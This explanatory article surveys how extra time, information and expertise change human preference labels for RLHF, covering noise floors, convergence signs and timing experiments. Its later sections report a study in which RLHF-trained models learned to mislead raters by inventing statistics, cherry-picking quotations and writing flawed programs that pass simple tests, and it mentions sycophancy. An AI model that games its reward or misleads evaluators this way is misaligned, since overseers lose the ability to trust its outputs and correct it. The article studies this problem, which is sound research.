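# How extra time, information and expertise change human preference labels for AI outputs

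## What a preference label is and how a change in it is measured

A preference label is a recorded human judgment that one output of an AI system is better than another, or that a single output is good, correct or harmful. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels in bulk to train models toward answers that people rate highly and to rank finished models. The people who give the labels (raters, also called annotators or evaluators) often work fast, know little about whoever asked the question, and have no special training in its subject. A rater with more time and relevant expertise might choose differently. Researchers have studied how often that happens, and whether the new choice is any better, by giving raters more time, more information, more expertise or an AI assistant, and then comparing the labels.

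### From a click to a trained model

The best-known way of training on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs from a language model. Second, if more than one rater judged the same outputs, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores outputs by predicting how people would judge them. Finally, the developer trains the language model further to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

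Most reward models rest on a short formula. Write $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The predicted chance that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the labels, and it treats correct and mistaken labels the same way. Random mistakes do limited damage because they usually shrink the gap between two answers without reversing it. Mistakes that most raters share are worse. If 60% of raters believe the same confidently stated falsehood, collecting more labels only makes the reward model more reliably score the false answer higher.

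The training data also omits much of the rater's opinion. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce this to a binary signal before training the reward model. He adds that the chosen answer is often not correct. The rater only preferred it to the other answer shown, and both may be wrong.

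Preference labels are also used to rank models. The public site Arena shows visitors two answers and lets them vote for one or declare a tie, and developers run smaller comparisons in-house. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models using 263 human comparisons from four raters and converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The best model scored 1,634, and a model trained on ordinary pairwise labels scored 1,465. On the standard Elo scale, a model with that lead is expected to win about 73% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to win rates from just over 50% to about 81%. A ranking built on a few hundred labels can shift a lot if a few dozen of them change.

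### What a rater sees, and for how long

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a typical preference-labeling task. It recruited 32 trained raters and showed them conversations from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, each with two candidate replies. The raters picked reply A, reply B or neutral, judging helpfulness in one set of conversations and harmlessness in another. Each rater made 100 choices per set. Software logged the movements through the page of the raters, who later watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud.

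Labels collected for actual training can be made with more care. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, with more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people independently judged each pair of replies on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and wrote a justification of one or two sentences. They could search the web but could not use AI tools. Raters were asked to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Those judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed work experience in software. The average item contained about 6,000 characters of conversation and replies, or roughly a thousand words, which takes around four minutes to read once without checking anything.

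Time per rating varies widely between projects. CH-Wang and colleagues' raters compared long answers about a source document and took an average of 419 seconds, or seven minutes, to make a simple choice between two. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, people used web research to check single sentences for factual accuracy, at about 25 ratings an hour. The expert raters in *JudgmentBench* (2026) were advised to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. That limit is generous for the field but short compared with the time a professional might need to find the flaw in a long contract or a research plan.

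### The idealized verdict

The worry about hurried labels rests on a comparison with an idealized verdict, which is what the rater would decide with ample time, all the relevant information and the needed skill. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses a similar concept, informed preferences, which are the ones a person would have if rational and informed. It contrasts these with revealed preferences, the ones a person's behaviour shows. On this account, revealed preferences make a poor target, partly because people sometimes want things that harm them and partly because they adapt their wants to what they expect to get.

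The gap between real labels and the idealized verdict matters in practice to people who train AI on human labels. RLHF rewards a model for answers that raters approve of, so if raters cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, the model learns to produce answers that look sound. Jain and colleagues give misleading information and sycophancy (flattery, or agreeing with whatever the user already believes) as examples, and expect the problem to grow as models take on work that people find hard to check. If real labels move toward the idealized verdict as conditions improve, developers can get better training data by paying for more time, better tools and better-qualified raters. If the labels change in no consistent direction, the extra spending produces a different dataset that is not clearly better.

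Nobody observes an idealized verdict, though. A researcher who wants informed preferences has to apply some corrective filter to the preferences people express, and *Position* (2024), a survey of work on alignment between people and AI, notes that the approach is then no longer strictly empirical. There may also be no existing informed preference to find. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people rarely have ready-made preferences in new situations and form them by reflecting. If so, the same person could reach different preferences through two sensible ways of reflecting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats preferences as stand-ins for values, which would make even a perfectly informed preference the wrong final target.

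How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for a rater. The first is to extend the judgment of the system's designers to cases they have no time for, for example by applying company policy. The idealized verdict is then whatever the designers would have said. The second is to supply evidence about some fact, such as whether a sentence is true, and here the idealized verdict is fairly clear because the facts settle it. The third is to hold a share of authority as a representative of the public. The idealized verdict is much less clear in this case, and a developer who overruled such raters on the ground that they would later have changed their minds would be taking away the authority that justified asking them.

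### Four things a study can measure

A study that collects labels under ordinary conditions and again under better ones can report at least four different numbers, which can vary independently.

The flip rate is the share of items whose label differs between the two conditions. It is easy to compute because it doesn't require a correct answer, but it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

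Accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference label, the one the study treats as correct. In mathematics or code the reference may come from a proof or a test, but very often it is another human judgment made with more care. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the "golden" labels came from high-quality human raters. If the reference is wrong on 5% of items, a perfect rater scores 95%. If the people who made the reference share a blind spot with the people being tested, both will miss the same errors and the score will be too high. Jain and colleagues expect golden labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and suspect that some domains, such as moral reasoning, already lack a good way to get them.

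Agreement is how often raters give the same label. Researchers usually report it as a kappa statistic, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues reached 0.47 on their pairwise choices. HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.89, but this is a weighted kappa, which penalizes small differences less than large ones. Wang and colleagues also calculated it only after keeping the three labels per item that agreed most and discarding items where even those three lay far apart. The 0.89 therefore describes the cleaned dataset, not how often two new raters would agree on a new pair. For comparison, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in one public dataset and 24% in another. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy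 either, since raters can all make the same mistake. Coyne argues that high agreement shouldn't even be expected when raters stand in for a diverse public.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model's output beats another's. It can stay the same while many labels flip, if equal numbers flip in each direction. It can also change when raters become more or less accurate, even if they have no bias toward either model, because random errors pull it toward 50%. If model X gives the better answer on 70% of prompts, raters who are right 80% of the time will produce a win rate of 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and raters who are right 90% of the time will produce one of 66%.

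A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past. One answer in each pair was personalized using stored facts about them, and the other was not. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalized answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%, and called the rest a tie. The personalized answers' win rate is 38.7% if ties count as losses and 48% if ties are excluded.

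### The noise floor

People do not always give the same label when they judge the same item twice. Any comparison of labels before and after a change in conditions therefore requires an estimate of the noise floor, which is the flip rate expected when the same kind of rater labels the same items again under the same conditions.

A small calculation shows how high it can be. Take items with two possible labels, one of them right, and two independent labels that each match the right answer 80% of the time. They differ when the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round:

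$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

So 32% of labels flip although nothing about the conditions has changed. Now let the second label come from better conditions that raise accuracy to 90%. Out of 100 items, the expected result is:

| | Second label right | Second label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First label right | 72 | 8 |
| First label wrong | 18 | 2 |

The labels differ on 26 items. Eighteen change from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, a net gain of 10 correct labels. The flip rate fell from 32% to 26% even though the labels improved, so someone who looked only at flip rates would conclude that the better conditions had less effect than leaving the conditions unchanged.

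The change in accuracy depends on the imbalance between flips from wrong to right and flips from right to wrong, and detecting an imbalance takes a fair number of items. If 18 of 100 labels flip from wrong to right and 8 flip the other way, accuracy rises by ten points, but a fair coin would split 26 flips at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. A study of 100 items could therefore easily miss a real gain of ten points. With two possible labels, the change in accuracy can't exceed the flip rate, so a flip rate of 3% rules out an improvement of more than three points.

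Measured noise floors are similar in size to the calculated one. Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%) and switched sides or moved to a tie in the other 32%. Strong preferences held up better than slight ones (74% against 59%). The 32% matches the calculated figure above only by coincidence, and it isn't evidence that these raters were "80% accurate", because the retest allowed ties and there was no right answer to match. The figure is also rough because it comes from only ten people. In *AttuneBench* (2026), one rater who was asked again weeks later about their own conversation matched their original pairwise choices 60% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a rater who scored the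 same chatbot reply 87 and then 54.

The weak point of the calculation is the word "independent". Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement and split its error into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, which makes every rater more prone to error. $\rho_i$ is the lasting tendencies of rater $i$. For example, somebody without medical knowledge may mislabel a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time they see it. $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary noise, such as tiredness or distraction, which makes one person call the same statement true one day and false the next. When the same person labels an item twice, difficulty and lasting tendencies stay fixed, so errors repeat and fewer labels flip than if the errors were independent. In the worked example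 with accuracies of 80% and 90%, the flip rate could be as low as 10% if every error in the second label were also an error in the first, or as high as 30% if the two labels were never wrong on the same item.

The right noise floor therefore depends on the study's design. If the same people label again, researchers should compare the flips with those in a same-person retest. If new people label in the better condition, researchers need a floor measured between different people, which will usually be higher.

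Shared error also limits what a developer can gain by asking more people. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, without better conditions for any of them. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes of five or six ratings per sentence were right 80.6% of the time. Independent errors would have put the majority near 90%. Training data often has only one label per pair. To imitate typical RLHF data collection, *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps a single randomly chosen label for each pair, so noise is not averaged out within a pair.

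### Five signs of convergence

A rise in accuracy settles the matter where a trustworthy reference exists. For many labels there is none, and the question becomes whether the judgments at least behave as though they were closing in on something. If labels converge on an idealized verdict as conditions improve, five things should be visible:

1. Changes run mostly one way. On a given item, raters who get better conditions move from answer A to answer B far more often than from B to A.
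2. Each further step changes less. Going from ten minutes to an hour alters fewer labels than going from one minute to ten, once the noise floor is taken off both.
3. The order and source of help do not matter. A rater who reads the evidence and then talks to an expert ends up where a rater who did it the other way round ends up, and two different experts or assistants lead to the same place.
4. The new verdict persists. Raters who come back later, with the help out of sight, still give it.
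5. Different raters move closer together, including those who started far apart.

None of these proves much alone. One-way change and growing agreement are especially easy to get without any gain in accuracy, because persuading all the raters toward the same answer produces both. Suppose raters are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, so that any two of them agree on 68% of items. They are then given the same AI assistant, which is also right 80% of the time with errors unrelated to theirs, and they always adopt its answer. Agreement rises to 100%, and all the changes on each item go in the same direction, but accuracy stays at 80%. Without a reference label, a researcher might mistake these changes for improvement.

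Real raters do not follow an assistant on every item, but it does influence them. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led them to over-rely on it and accept wrong answers they would have caught alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that when a system is trained on expressed preferences, its success at satisfying them does not show whether it respects people's agency or wins compliance by shaping what they come to want.

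If raters' labels change in the same way whichever assistant helps them, persuasion is a less likely explanation. When one group of raters works with an assistant that argues for answer A and another with an assistant that argues for B, raters who merely follow their assistant will end up further apart than they began. Raters who are learning something should reach the same answer, provided both groups can get the same evidence. Adding a second source of help with a different bias is therefore one of the more informative things a study can do, and it takes little work compared with building a reference label that no assistant has influenced.

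## Giving people more time on the same question

More time is the simplest improvement to a rater's conditions. A rater who works alone has no assistant to follow, so any change in the label comes from the rater's own thinking or research. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) recorded such changes by collecting fast, medium and slow answers from the same person to the same question. Their participants judged numerical estimates and political claims rather than AI outputs, so the results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

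Careful judgments can take hours each, and training a model takes many of them. The project's team, from Oxford University and the research organisation Ought, hoped that a model could learn to predict slow judgments from a few slow ones and many fast ones. They also had a safety motive, because they believed that building AI to imitate human decisions is promising only if it imitates the careful ones.

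### The same person after seconds and after minutes

In the estimation task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for instance whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had to reason it out without looking anything up. In the political task, they judged whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true, and they could use a search engine. In both tasks, they answered with a probability instead of yes or no.

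| | Estimates | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the fast answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for the medium answer | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Extra time for the slow answer | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Online search | No | Yes |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Reference label | Computed by the researchers | Verdict of professional fact-checkers |

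Many fast answers were 50%, and people became more confident in one direction or the other over the following minutes. Those who were confident at the start rarely changed their answer. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped.

They do not state the size of the gain, but their tests of prediction models show how accurate the slow answers were. One model, which they call clairvoyant, predicted that everyone would give the correct answer with full confidence, so its error against people's slow answers is also the error of the slow answers themselves. On the data held out for testing, this mean squared error was 0.216 for estimates and 0.242 for political claims. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which is barely worse than people did on political claims with up to eight minutes and a search engine.

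Overconfidence explains much of this. Write $p$ for a slow answer and $y$ for the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). Then

$$\text{mean of }(p-y)^2 = \text{mean of }(p-0.5)^2 + 0.25 - m$$

where $m$ is how far the answers lay, on average, from 50% toward the correct side. The team also tested a model that always predicted 50%. Its error on political claims was 0.137, which is the first term on the right. That makes $m$ about 0.145, so people gave the correct side an average probability of about 65%. If they had been right as often as their stated probabilities implied, the average would have been about 77%. The figures for estimates are similar, at 67% and 78%. A participant's confidence after several minutes was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

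### Why the gain was small

Evans and colleagues blame the tasks first. Many questions were so easy that people answered with near certainty, and others were so hard that their answers stayed close to 50%. People are also reluctant to keep working when more work is unlikely to help. They recommend using tasks that need more research and where each bit of extra effort slightly improves the answer. They also tried a task much closer to preference labeling, in which they asked researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

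The design probably hid some of the effect as well. Participants could stop early, so a "slow" answer might have taken 30 seconds or less. The comparison therefore measures the effect of offering people more time, which will be smaller than the effect of using it if many people stop early. Participants also revised an earlier answer. Some may have kept a weak first guess to stay consistent, while others may have changed theirs only because they were invited to reconsider. A second group that gave a single answer after the full time would have helped separate these effects from the effect of time.

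For political claims, more time also meant more information, because people had little time to search in the first 30 seconds but plenty in the six minutes added later. The data cannot show whether they improved by thinking longer or by finding the right web page. The longest total time was 4 minutes 15 seconds for an estimate and eight minutes for a claim, so a small gain here is weak evidence of how much people would gain from an afternoon.

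The participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities, and half of them answered five or fewer questions in each task. The team had piloted the study with paid crowd workers but could not find a payment scheme that made them try hard without cheating. Workers might enter 50% every time or look up the estimates. A company that pays raters by the hour has the same problem, because paying for more time doesn't guarantee that raters will think more.

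### Why a rater's own speed is weak evidence

A cheaper kind of study lets people work at their own pace and compares quick answers with slow ones. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) did this in *Interrupting the Chain* with 504 people, who judged news fragments written by people or language models. The median judgment took 34 seconds. Judgments that took 34 seconds or less were right about whether the news was true 67.3% of the time, compared with 74.1% for slower ones. When people judged whether a person or a machine had written the text, accuracy was 47.8% for the faster judgments and 56.4% for the slower ones.

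Participants chose how long to take, however, so the extra time may not explain the difference between fast and slow answers. Careful people may work slowly and also know more about the news. Tiredness could also produce the difference. Accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% over a participant's first ten judgments to 60.9% by the third ten, and if people also sped up as they tired, quick answers would be less accurate even if speed itself had no effect. Loth and colleagues call the difference descriptive and exploratory, and they did not run a test that accounts for several judgments coming from the same person.

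Other studies that did not assign response times have conflicting results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to tell AI images from photographs. Fast decisions were close to chance, and accuracy rose with viewing time. But in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), slower answers were no more accurate. In that study, 80 people judged which earlier sentence in an AI's written reasoning had influenced a later one, and they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Rereading may not help much if readers misunderstand how the model uses its own text.

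People decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when two are close, so a fast choice doesn't necessarily mean an intuitive one. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 25 people chose between keeping more money and giving more to someone else. Selfish choices took a median of 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the experiment contained more choices in which the selfish option was much more attractive. The difference in speed disappeared after accounting for how strongly each person preferred one option, so it was not evidence that selfishness is intuitive and generosity takes thought.

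Psychologists often describe such choices with a drift-diffusion model. In it, a person keeps a running tally of impressions for and against each option and decides when the tally reaches a threshold on either side. Write $v$ for the average pull toward the better option and $k$ for the distance to the threshold. With the random noise scaled to 1, the model gives

$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2kv}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{k}{v}\tanh(kv)$$

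The formula for the choice has the same shape as the one for reward models, with $2kv$ in place of the gap between two scores. Some example values, with time in arbitrary units:

| | Pull $v$ | Threshold $k$ | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair, hasty rater | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Close pair, hasty rater | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Close pair, patient rater | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

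Pairs of outputs that are harder to compare make raters slower and less accurate, while more patience makes raters slower and more accurate. Ordinary timing data mix the two effects, so slow answers can be more accurate than fast ones, less accurate or no different, depending on which effect dominates.

Some researchers read a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, which lets them extract more information from each label. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding decision times to the choices clearly improved reward learning on image preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include these times, and argues that they should.

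Speed has proved less useful so far on real comparisons of text. *ResponseRank* tried it as a measure of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowd workers and four labels per pair, comparing each worker's times only with that worker's other times. Speed did not help, probably because MultiPref's raters also had to mark the strength of each preference, rate separate qualities and justify their answers, so the recorded time covered far more than the choice. Using agreement among the four raters instead raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 points over ordinary training.

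### What raters do before they choose

Total time also doesn't show what a rater spent it on. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked what raters read as they compared chatbot replies. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset for helpfulness. The page blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what each rater read and in what order. The study's dataset is called PreferRead.

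Raters reread something in 54% of trials. They returned to the reply they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the rejected reply in 25.4% and to the prompt in 26.1%. Among raters who reread anything, 74% went back to their chosen reply last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this is a final check before submitting. If so, raters spend part of what looks like deliberation time confirming a choice they have more or less made, instead of looking for faults in it.

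Raters also often stopped before the end of a reply, skipping about 22 words on average in the one they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. They could easily miss a serious error near the end. Still, raters who agreed with each other had not read noticeably more of the text than raters who disagreed.

Raters who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two replies more often. Raters who disagreed also read about 7% more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). This fits the idea that close pairs slow people down, but it doesn't show that slow reading causes disagreement. PreferRead also has no reference labels, so the results don't show that the raters who agreed were right. The method probably changes behaviour too, since some participants in a pilot complained that uncovering the text with a mouse slowed them down.

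### Experiments that assign time at random

Randomly assigning how much time people get makes the people and items in each time condition alike on average, which may not be true when comparing naturally fast and slow judgments. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with people comparing chatbot answers. Tests of RLHF-trained models have used fixed time limits, so they can't show how more time would have changed people's judgments. The closest evidence comes from studies of people judging whether something is real or true.

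In the largest such experiment, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), more than 50,000 website visitors judged whether images were photographs or AI-generated. After the first five images, the site randomly limited viewing time to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds per image, or set no limit. Accuracy on AI images was 72% at one second, 77% at five, 80% at ten and 82% at twenty, and removing the limit added almost nothing. These shrinking gains in accuracy are one sign of convergence. On real photographs, accuracy levelled off at 77% by five seconds, perhaps because a photograph seldom contains anything that proves it is real.

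Accuracy changed much more on some individual images than it did on average. Only 27% of viewers recognised one AI image as AI-generated after one second, but 70% did after twenty. A majority vote among one-second viewers would have mislabelled that image however many people voted. The share of AI images that viewers identified less often than chance fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty.

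Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent written news items to the phones of 110 students over two weeks. Some items were originals, and others were GPT-4 rewrites that were either faithful or contained added false information. Students were randomly given either seven seconds or as long as they liked to read an item, and then rated how likely it was to be accurate on a five-point scale. The limit raised ratings of false news by 0.22 points and had no clear effect on ratings of true news, so the gap between the two shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Because the text vanished before the questions appeared, the seven-second condition also tested memory. An earlier experiment with ordinary headlines, *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but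 does not alter response bias*, limited answering time to six seconds and also found that people became worse at telling true from false.

All these limits are in seconds. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested longer ones, though on people writing essays instead of rating outputs. The 393 participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of conflicting documents and argue for a decision. The longer limit substantially improved the essays of people who started without a chatbot, but made little difference for people who had one from the start.

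## Raters under time limits and models trained to win approval

The time experiments varied how long people had to judge the same material. Training a model on preference labels changes the material itself, and raters who coped with the old outputs may do worse on the new ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, with the same time limit and pay. The models had only about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even then, so we can infer little from the results about what current systems can do. But few other experiments with real people have measured how training a model to win approval affects how accurately people judge its answers.

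### Correctness, approval and the training score

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that developers often treat as one:

- $R^*$ is correctness, which is what the developer wants. Establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit, so it costs too much to use at scale.
- $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of one person with limited time.
- $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic score used in training, usually from a reward model that imitates $R^{\text{human}}$.

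Training responds only to $R^{\text{train}}$, so the language model can also learn to exploit any weakness that the score has picked up from raters.

Researchers already knew that a training score can keep rising after real quality has started to fall. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes an experiment in which a large reward model stood in for true human preferences. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and a language model then trained against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's score peaked and fell. But a person might still have noticed that those outputs were bad. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether outputs that exploit the training reward $R^{\text{train}}$ also fool people, whose judgments are not used directly in the training run.

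### The same raters before and after training

The reading task used questions about long stories and articles from *QuALITY*, a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and argued for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for its problem, an average of 34.

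The team trained two versions of the reading model, one with a task-specific reward model built from human verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the other with a general reward model built from votes on Arena. Too few human labels existed for programs, so the team used a simple rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot, raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's verdicts correlated with a rater's at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two raters.

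Raters judged outputs for 250 questions in each task. They did not know which version of the model had written an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| | Reading, task-specific score | Reading, general score | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
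| Change in approval of all outputs | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general score. Random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time on the reading task, so the raters were only slightly better than chance before RLHF, and worse than chance after the model was trained on the task-specific score.

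The figures also allow a rough check on where the new errors came from. Write $A$ for the share of outputs that raters approve, $E$ for their error rate, $c$ for the share of outputs that are correct and $W$ for the share that are wrong but approved. Errors are either wrong outputs approved or right outputs rejected, so

$$A + E = 2W + c$$

If $c$ stays the same, the change in $W$ is half the sum of the changes in $A$ and $E$. For programs, $W$ rises by about 14 points, which accounts for all the extra errors. For reading with the task-specific score, the rise in $W$ accounts for about 11 of the 16 extra points of error. The other five come from raters rejecting right answers more often, so training on that task did more than make every answer sound convincing.

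The second row of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. On those questions, RLHF with the general score raised approval from 46.7% to 70.2%, which someone ranking the two versions by approval would have counted as progress. A win rate can mislead in the same way. Random mistakes only pull it toward 50%, but here the raters' accuracy depended on which model had written the output, and mistakes of that kind can put the worse model ahead.

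Reduced effort does not explain the decline. Reading raters used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones (71% with the task-specific reading score, 76% with the general one and 90% with programs). The programming figure is based on ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is borderline.

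Labels can therefore get worse even when raters are as careful and skilled as before. A group's accuracy applies to the outputs they judged, so a developer who measured it before training the model cannot assume it still holds afterwards.

### How the wrong outputs got past raters

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. The early inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical, and raters noticed, but after training they looked like real support. In one case the trained model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out real sentences that seemed to favour the wrong option, which is harder to catch because a rater who checks will find them in the passage. Its arguments were also more consistent than those from before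 RLHF, which had sometimes defended one option and then switched to the other, giving raters an easy clue.

The programs changed in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Raters often began by looking for lines likely to fail on unusual inputs, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote fewer of those. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code tested it instead, and the programs tended to pass the three to five tests these raters wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, and the rater accepted it. The same rater rejected the untrained model's program for that problem, which passed 58.3% of the tests but had a mistake that was easy to find.

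This can happen without any intent to deceive. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and if the score is based on two simple tests, a program only has to handle simple inputs to score well.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. On the reading task, raters often chose "unsure", because training had rewarded the right option without making the argument persuasive. The flawed score is therefore a more likely cause of the misleading outputs than reinforcement learning itself.

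### Whether three minutes was the problem

Three minutes is too short to read an average passage in full. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,750 words. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At 240 words a minute, one reading takes about 16 minutes. In three minutes a rater can read about 720 words, or a fifth of the passage, and also has to read the model's argument in that time.

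Raters can skip to the relevant part of a text, but that doesn't always work. Pang and colleagues gave five people 45 seconds each with the text and picked out the questions that most of them got wrong, which were about half of the total. On these harder questions, readers said 26% of the time that answering required at least a third of the text. With no time limit, the majority answer of three new readers was right on 93.5% of all the questions.

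Time matters a great deal for these questions, partly because Pang and colleagues paid question writers a bonus for questions that hurried readers got wrong and unhurried readers got right. The readers in that study also chose among four options and saw no AI argument, so the 93.5% is not an estimate of how well Wen and colleagues' raters would have done with an hour each.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their results do not show whether longer limits would have prevented the whole problem. A developer could give extra time to the people whose labels train the reward model or to the people who check the finished model, and the results have different implications for each.

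On the first use, the task-specific reward model is a partial counterexample. Its labels came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, whose judges had no time limit. The model trained on that score still misled people, and it produced the largest rise in raters' errors. But Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story. The experiment was about supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor, so they saw only arguments about the story, with a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The case shows that removing the time limit is not enough when raters lack information. It does not show what would have happened with labels from people who had both unlimited time and the text.

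There is no direct evidence on the second use. Extra time would probably help on the reading task, since raters could look up a quotation and find that it isn't there. The benefit is less clear for programs, because raters who spend another twenty minutes writing the same kind of simple test will keep seeing the program pass. Extra time helps there only if they test more difficult inputs or work through the logic.

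### The dispute over the training set-up

The main criticism concerns how the models were trained. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the story when it scored answers. Each received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded right.

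The code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, so the language model was missing most of the story too. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and it judged the text insufficient in about 86–88% of cases. A model that lacks the information to find the answer and is scored on how its argument sounds can learn little except how to sound right. When they repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

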